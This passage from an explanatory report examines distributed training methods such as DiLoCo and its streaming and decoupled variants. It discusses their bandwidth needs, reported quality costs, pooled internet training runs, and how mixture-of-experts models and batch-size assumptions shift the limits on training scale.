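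Later versions of DiLoCo spread out the traffic. In Streaming DiLoCo, the sites send a different slice of the model at each step and keep training while it travels. Decoupled DiLoCo, in the bottom row of the table of failures, also lets groups train without waiting for one another. A central program combines the updates that have arrived, and a group that falls behind picks up the newer parameters when it returns.

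Douillard reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, about a millionth of the bandwidth in Epoch AI's design.

In the largest published comparison of quality, Douillard and colleagues trained a smaller model, with 5 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens across eight groups. It averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training, and 58.8 on image benchmarks, compared with 58.7. Models with up to 9 billion parameters, trained on less text, also matched ordinary training.

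Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) is less favourable, citing earlier work in which going from one site to eight reduced quality as much as cutting the computation by a factor of 1.5. Google's newer results suggest a smaller drop. In its tests of ordinary training, a model with about 20 times the computation scored 10 points higher on text, so a 1.5-fold cut should lower the score by around 1.4 points. The measured drop was 0.3 points.

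All of these tests are tiny by the standards of leading models. The 5-billion-parameter run took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of Grok 4's. There are also reasons to doubt that small, short tests reveal the full cost:

- *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) notes that most studies compare how well models predict text and seldom how they perform after further training for particular tasks.
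- Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated DiLoCo over long fibre links with a network of only 22,000 parameters. Rounding each update to 4 bits raised the final error by 1.8 per cent after 40 exchanges and by 86 per cent after 640, because the copies drifted apart. The penalty disappeared when the hub applied exactly the same rounded update as the sites.
- *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes the exchange itself as still heavy on bandwidth and easily held up by slow machines. Its looser version came close to the quality of ordinary DiLoCo, but only in models of up to about a billion parameters.

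*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes runs that one developer spreads over many sites from runs in which many contributors pool their machines. Contributors' links are far slower, so pooled runs depend on methods like DiLoCo. The run that trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, alternated 38 minutes of training with 7 minutes of communication. By late 2025 the largest pooled runs had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train Grok 4. Pooled runs have since grown to 72 billion parameters with Covenant-72B, according to 0G, which sells a competing system.

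A developer with its own data centres has less reason to accept any loss of quality. Losing 5 per cent of the computation in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design would waste $12 billion worth of chips and buildings, while the fibre that avoids the loss costs $410 million. For such developers, the bigger benefit of Decoupled DiLoCo is that a failure in one group of chips does not stop the rest.

### Assumptions that have changed

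Epoch AI's 2024 calculations assumed dense models, in which every token uses every parameter. Most leading developers now train mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only some of the parameters. These need more bandwidth for the same computation because the sites still exchange gradients for all the parameters. In the 10-gigawatt design, each token uses one parameter in 18, so the traffic per FLOP is 18 times that of a dense model. Mixture-of-experts models also lower the limit set by communication delay unless they allow larger batches, and researchers have not established that they do.

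Both 2024 analyses used the Chinchilla rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, but Llama 3.1 405B trained on about 40. For the same computation, a higher ratio means a smaller model and more updates. The rule for the cross-country run gives the same bandwidth cap at any ratio, because the smaller model sends less data per update. Total delay increases, however, because training on four times as many tokens per parameter takes twice as many updates.

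The caps apply to runs that learn from existing text. In reinforcement learning, much of the computation goes into generating attempts, and a site that generates them needs only an updated copy of the model's parameters now and then. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, on attempts collected over the internet from more than 800 machines. The machines that generated attempts did four times as much computing as those that trained the model.

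The assumption about batch size matters most. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of a run's computation. DeepSeek reported faster growth, roughly with the cube root, which raises their limit for efficient training from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^33 FLOP. The rule of Bergsma and colleagues amounts to growth with the fourth root, between the two, but starts from a much larger batch. Using that rule in Epoch AI's simplest case for the latency wall raises the cap from 6 × 10^31 to roughly 6 × 10^35 FLOP. A run that large would need more than a year of the world's energy, even on chips at the estimated energy floor.

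If that rule holds, delay will not limit any run that a developer could afford. But 1.1 billion tokens is 17 times DeepSeek's largest batch for V3, and no developer has reported a run with batches that large. Larger sites will soon make it possible to test the lower estimates. From early 2028, Meta's planned Hyperion site could perform about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days if it matched the efficiency of Llama's training. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected H100s to start losing efficiency near that amount of compute.
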